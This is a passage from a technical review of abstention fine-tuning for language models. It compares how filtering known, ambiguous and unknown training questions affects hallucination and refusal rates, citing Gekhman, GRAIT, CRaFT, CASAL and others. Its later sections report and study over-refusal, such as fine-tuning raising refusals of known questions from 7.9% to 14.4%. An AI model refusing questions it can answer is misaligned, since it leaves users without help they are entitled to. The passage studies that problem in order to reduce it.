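Training on known claims alone made the model's statements more reliable and caused far more refusals, even though the number of refusals in the training set didn't change. How often a model refuses therefore doesn't depend only on the balance of targets. The model may learn more easily to associate refusals with unfamiliar facts when every answer in the training set contains only familiar ones. Mixing in unknown claims removed nearly all of the gain in reliability, since the models trained on 50% and 0% known claims were about equally reliable.

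They also varied how strictly the filter defined "known", with the number of refusals fixed at 100, which is the closest counterpart to changing GeoDe's retained fraction. Their default rule kept 79.4% of the factual claims, and the strictest, which discarded more borderline claims, kept 53.6%. On the biographies of obscure people, the strictest rule raised the share of supported claims from 43.9% to 49.8%. On a broader collection of topics, it slightly lowered that share, from 82.8% to 82.3%, and reduced the number of supported claims from 6,006 to 5,206.

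A less aggressive filter, which deletes claims to which the model assigns a low probability, avoided this drawback. On the broader topics, it raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 81.2%, and the number of supported claims rose slightly, from 8,059 to 8,111.

### When ambiguous questions help

The strongest evidence against discarding ambiguous questions comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on equal-sized sets of questions from each SliCK category, always with the correct answer as the target. The test questions covered different facts, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. They trained each model for 50 epochs and also recorded its accuracy at the best earlier stopping point, usually after five to ten epochs.

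| Training questions | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions | All test questions after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 98.7% | 60.1% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 98.4% | 69.9% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 95.0% | 59.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 52.9% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 98.0% | 67.6% | 41.8% |

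Training on facts that the model sometimes got wrong (MaybeKnown) worked better than training on facts it always got right. Almost all of the advantage came from test questions that were themselves ambiguous, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. The natural mixture did just as well with early stopping, so it was enough to keep MaybeKnown questions in the training set rather than train only on them.

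Unknown facts did most of their harm during long training. With early stopping, removing them from a mixed training set made almost no difference, because the model had learned few of them by then. To measure the effect over time, Gekhman and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown examples the model has learned. In a set that is half known and half unknown, learning only the known half gives a predicted accuracy of about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers it to 36.4%.

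This matters for GeoDe because its probe sometimes assigns a reference answer to a question that the model doesn't know. Those mistakes may do little damage because GeoDe trains for only three epochs, but short training isn't always safe. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it for three epochs on a set in which one kind of fact, such as university majors, was entirely new. The model's accuracy on facts of that kind that it had already learned fell by more than half.

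In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) sorted about 169,000 questions into the SliCK categories for Qwen2-7B, trained the model only on the MaybeKnown ones, and then sorted all the questions again. Of the questions that had been WeaklyKnown, 31% moved up to a better-known category, although none of them had been in the training set.

Some of this movement was measurement error. When Li and colleagues tested the same model twice with no training in between, about 5% of the WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions moved to a higher category. After training, 10.7% did, so chance could explain nearly half the apparent improvement in these two categories. Even with 170 answers per question, 22% of MaybeKnown questions changed category on the second test.

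Li and colleagues then trained the model again on the questions that were MaybeKnown after the first round, together with some HighlyKnown ones. This raised Qwen2's test accuracy from 32.98% to 33.80% and LLaMA3-8B's from 39.16% to 39.59%. Further rounds didn't help Qwen2. The gains are small, but the reshuffling of questions between categories supports the idea behind CRaFT's change filter, that a question can become answerable during training.

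### Why the results can be compatible

Gekhman and colleagues gave every ambiguous question its correct answer as the target, so grading the model again wouldn't have changed any targets. In abstention fine-tuning with labels from a single answer, a question the model gets right half the time has an even chance of getting "I don't know" as its target instead of the correct answer. The same question can therefore be a good training example in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment but a source of noise in abstention fine-tuning.

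The experiments also reward different behaviour. Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy in models that had to answer everything, so a wrong answer cost no more than a refusal would have. If a wrong answer costs λ points, a correct one earns one point and a refusal earns zero, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being correct is above

λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of two points for a wrong answer, answering scores better than refusing only if accuracy is above 66.7%. The model answered 60.1% of the MaybeKnown test questions correctly after training on HighlyKnown questions, so it would have scored better by refusing them all. After training on MaybeKnown questions, it answered 69.9% correctly, which is enough to make answering the better choice. Discarding ambiguous questions could therefore keep the model from becoming accurate enough to make similar questions worth answering.

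In GRAIT's experiment with known questions, the most ambiguous ones had correct answers as their targets. Training on them produced the most correct answers, as Gekhman and colleagues' results would suggest, but also the most wrong answers, which the Truthful Helpfulness Score penalises heavily.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping every example in a set with equal numbers of known and unknown questions, but changing the targets of the unknown ones to "I don't know". They counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly even occasionally, so nearly all ambiguous questions kept their correct answers. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with training on reference answers for every question, correct answers fell from 43.0% to about 36.3% of all test questions, while wrong answers fell from 57.0% to about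 22.4%. After 50 epochs, the model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, whereas the model trained only on reference answers got worse.

They didn't compare this with discarding the ambiguous questions. A useful experiment would train three models: one without GeoDe's near-boundary questions, one with those questions and their graded labels, and one with those questions and their correct answers. All three would need the same number of examples and should be compared at several refusal rates. If the model trained on correct answers did best, the labels would be the problem and the questions would be worth keeping.

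### Earlier work on hard examples

Earlier research on other kinds of classifiers showed that hard examples can help or hurt. In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues tracked the probability a model gave to each example's assigned label during training. Training on the examples where this probability varied most gave the best results on new kinds of data. When the training set was small, the model also needed some easy examples to learn at all. Examples whose assigned labels consistently received low probabilities were often mislabelled.

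*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) studied when to discard easy or hard examples. Its mathematical model ranks examples by distance from a classifier's boundary, much as GeoDe does. In the model, it is better to keep the examples nearest the boundary when data is plentiful and the farthest ones when data is scarce. However, the model assumes that every label is correct, and the labels near GeoDe's boundary are in doubt.

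### Alternatives to discarding

**Soft labels** would represent an ambiguous question by a probability instead of a single target. If a model answers a question correctly seven times out of ten, a developer could include seven copies with the answer as the target and three with "I don't know", or draw the target at random with the same odds in each epoch. The model's probability of refusing should then settle near 30%. After training, the developer could set how cautious the model is by choosing a threshold for that probability.

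Soft labels need either repeated answers or a well-calibrated probe. Soft labels from the probe also wouldn't help with questions that it can't separate into known and unknown, because it would assign about 50% even to those the model always gets right or always gets wrong. None of the abstention experiments discussed here compares soft labels with a filter.

**Lowering the weights** of doubtful examples reduces their influence without discarding them. Suppose a calibrated probe's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each example has the weight |2p − 1|, which is zero at the boundary and one at the extremes. Wrong labels would then account for about 17% of the total weight, compared with 25% if all examples counted equally. Keeping only the quarter of examples farthest from the boundary would lower that share to about 6%, but weighting would preserve more of the data. By a standard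 formula, the weighted set's effective sample size would be 75% of the full set's.

Of these experiments, only GRAIT directly tests weighting examples, and the effect is small. Across two models and four datasets, its weights changed the score by −0.5 to 1.4 points, with an average gain of 0.7. These weights depend on gradients, so weights based on distance could do better or worse.

With **stated confidence**, the model gives a confidence level with its answer. R-Tuning's main method does a simple version of this by adding "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to the reference answer. A finer scale would let the target for an ambiguous question include a level such as "about 60% sure". *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach, adjusting its targets to the share of correct samples. Without such training, stated confidence is a poor guide, as Moreno Cencerrado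 and colleagues found on TriviaQA.

**Rewards** remove the need for fixed targets. In TruthRL, the penalty for a wrong answer is as large as the reward for a correct one. If the reward for abstaining is zero, the model gets the same average reward for answering as for abstaining on a question it gets right half the time. An ambiguous question then does not need a label, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts.

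Changing the training objective can also reduce over-refusal. Yang and colleagues trained models with several methods, using labels from CASAL's rule. The original model refused 7.9% of known TriviaQA questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 10.0% and direct preference optimisation to 14.4%, while CASAL's own objective, which acts on the hidden states, lowered it to 7.3%. CASAL also reduced hallucinations as much as the other methods did, using 640 training examples instead of 12,800.

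An alternative to removing doubtful examples is to **add clear ones**. Dang and colleagues report that a small number of known facts near the end of training substantially reduced the hallucinations caused by new facts. They also found that new facts did much less harm when the training set included known facts of the same kind, and that without them even a small number of new facts caused severe errors. A distance filter could create the same problem if it discarded nearly all the known questions on a topic but kept a few unknown ones that the probe had mislabelled "known". Checking the retained questions topic by topic would reveal this, and restoring some clearly known questions might fix it.
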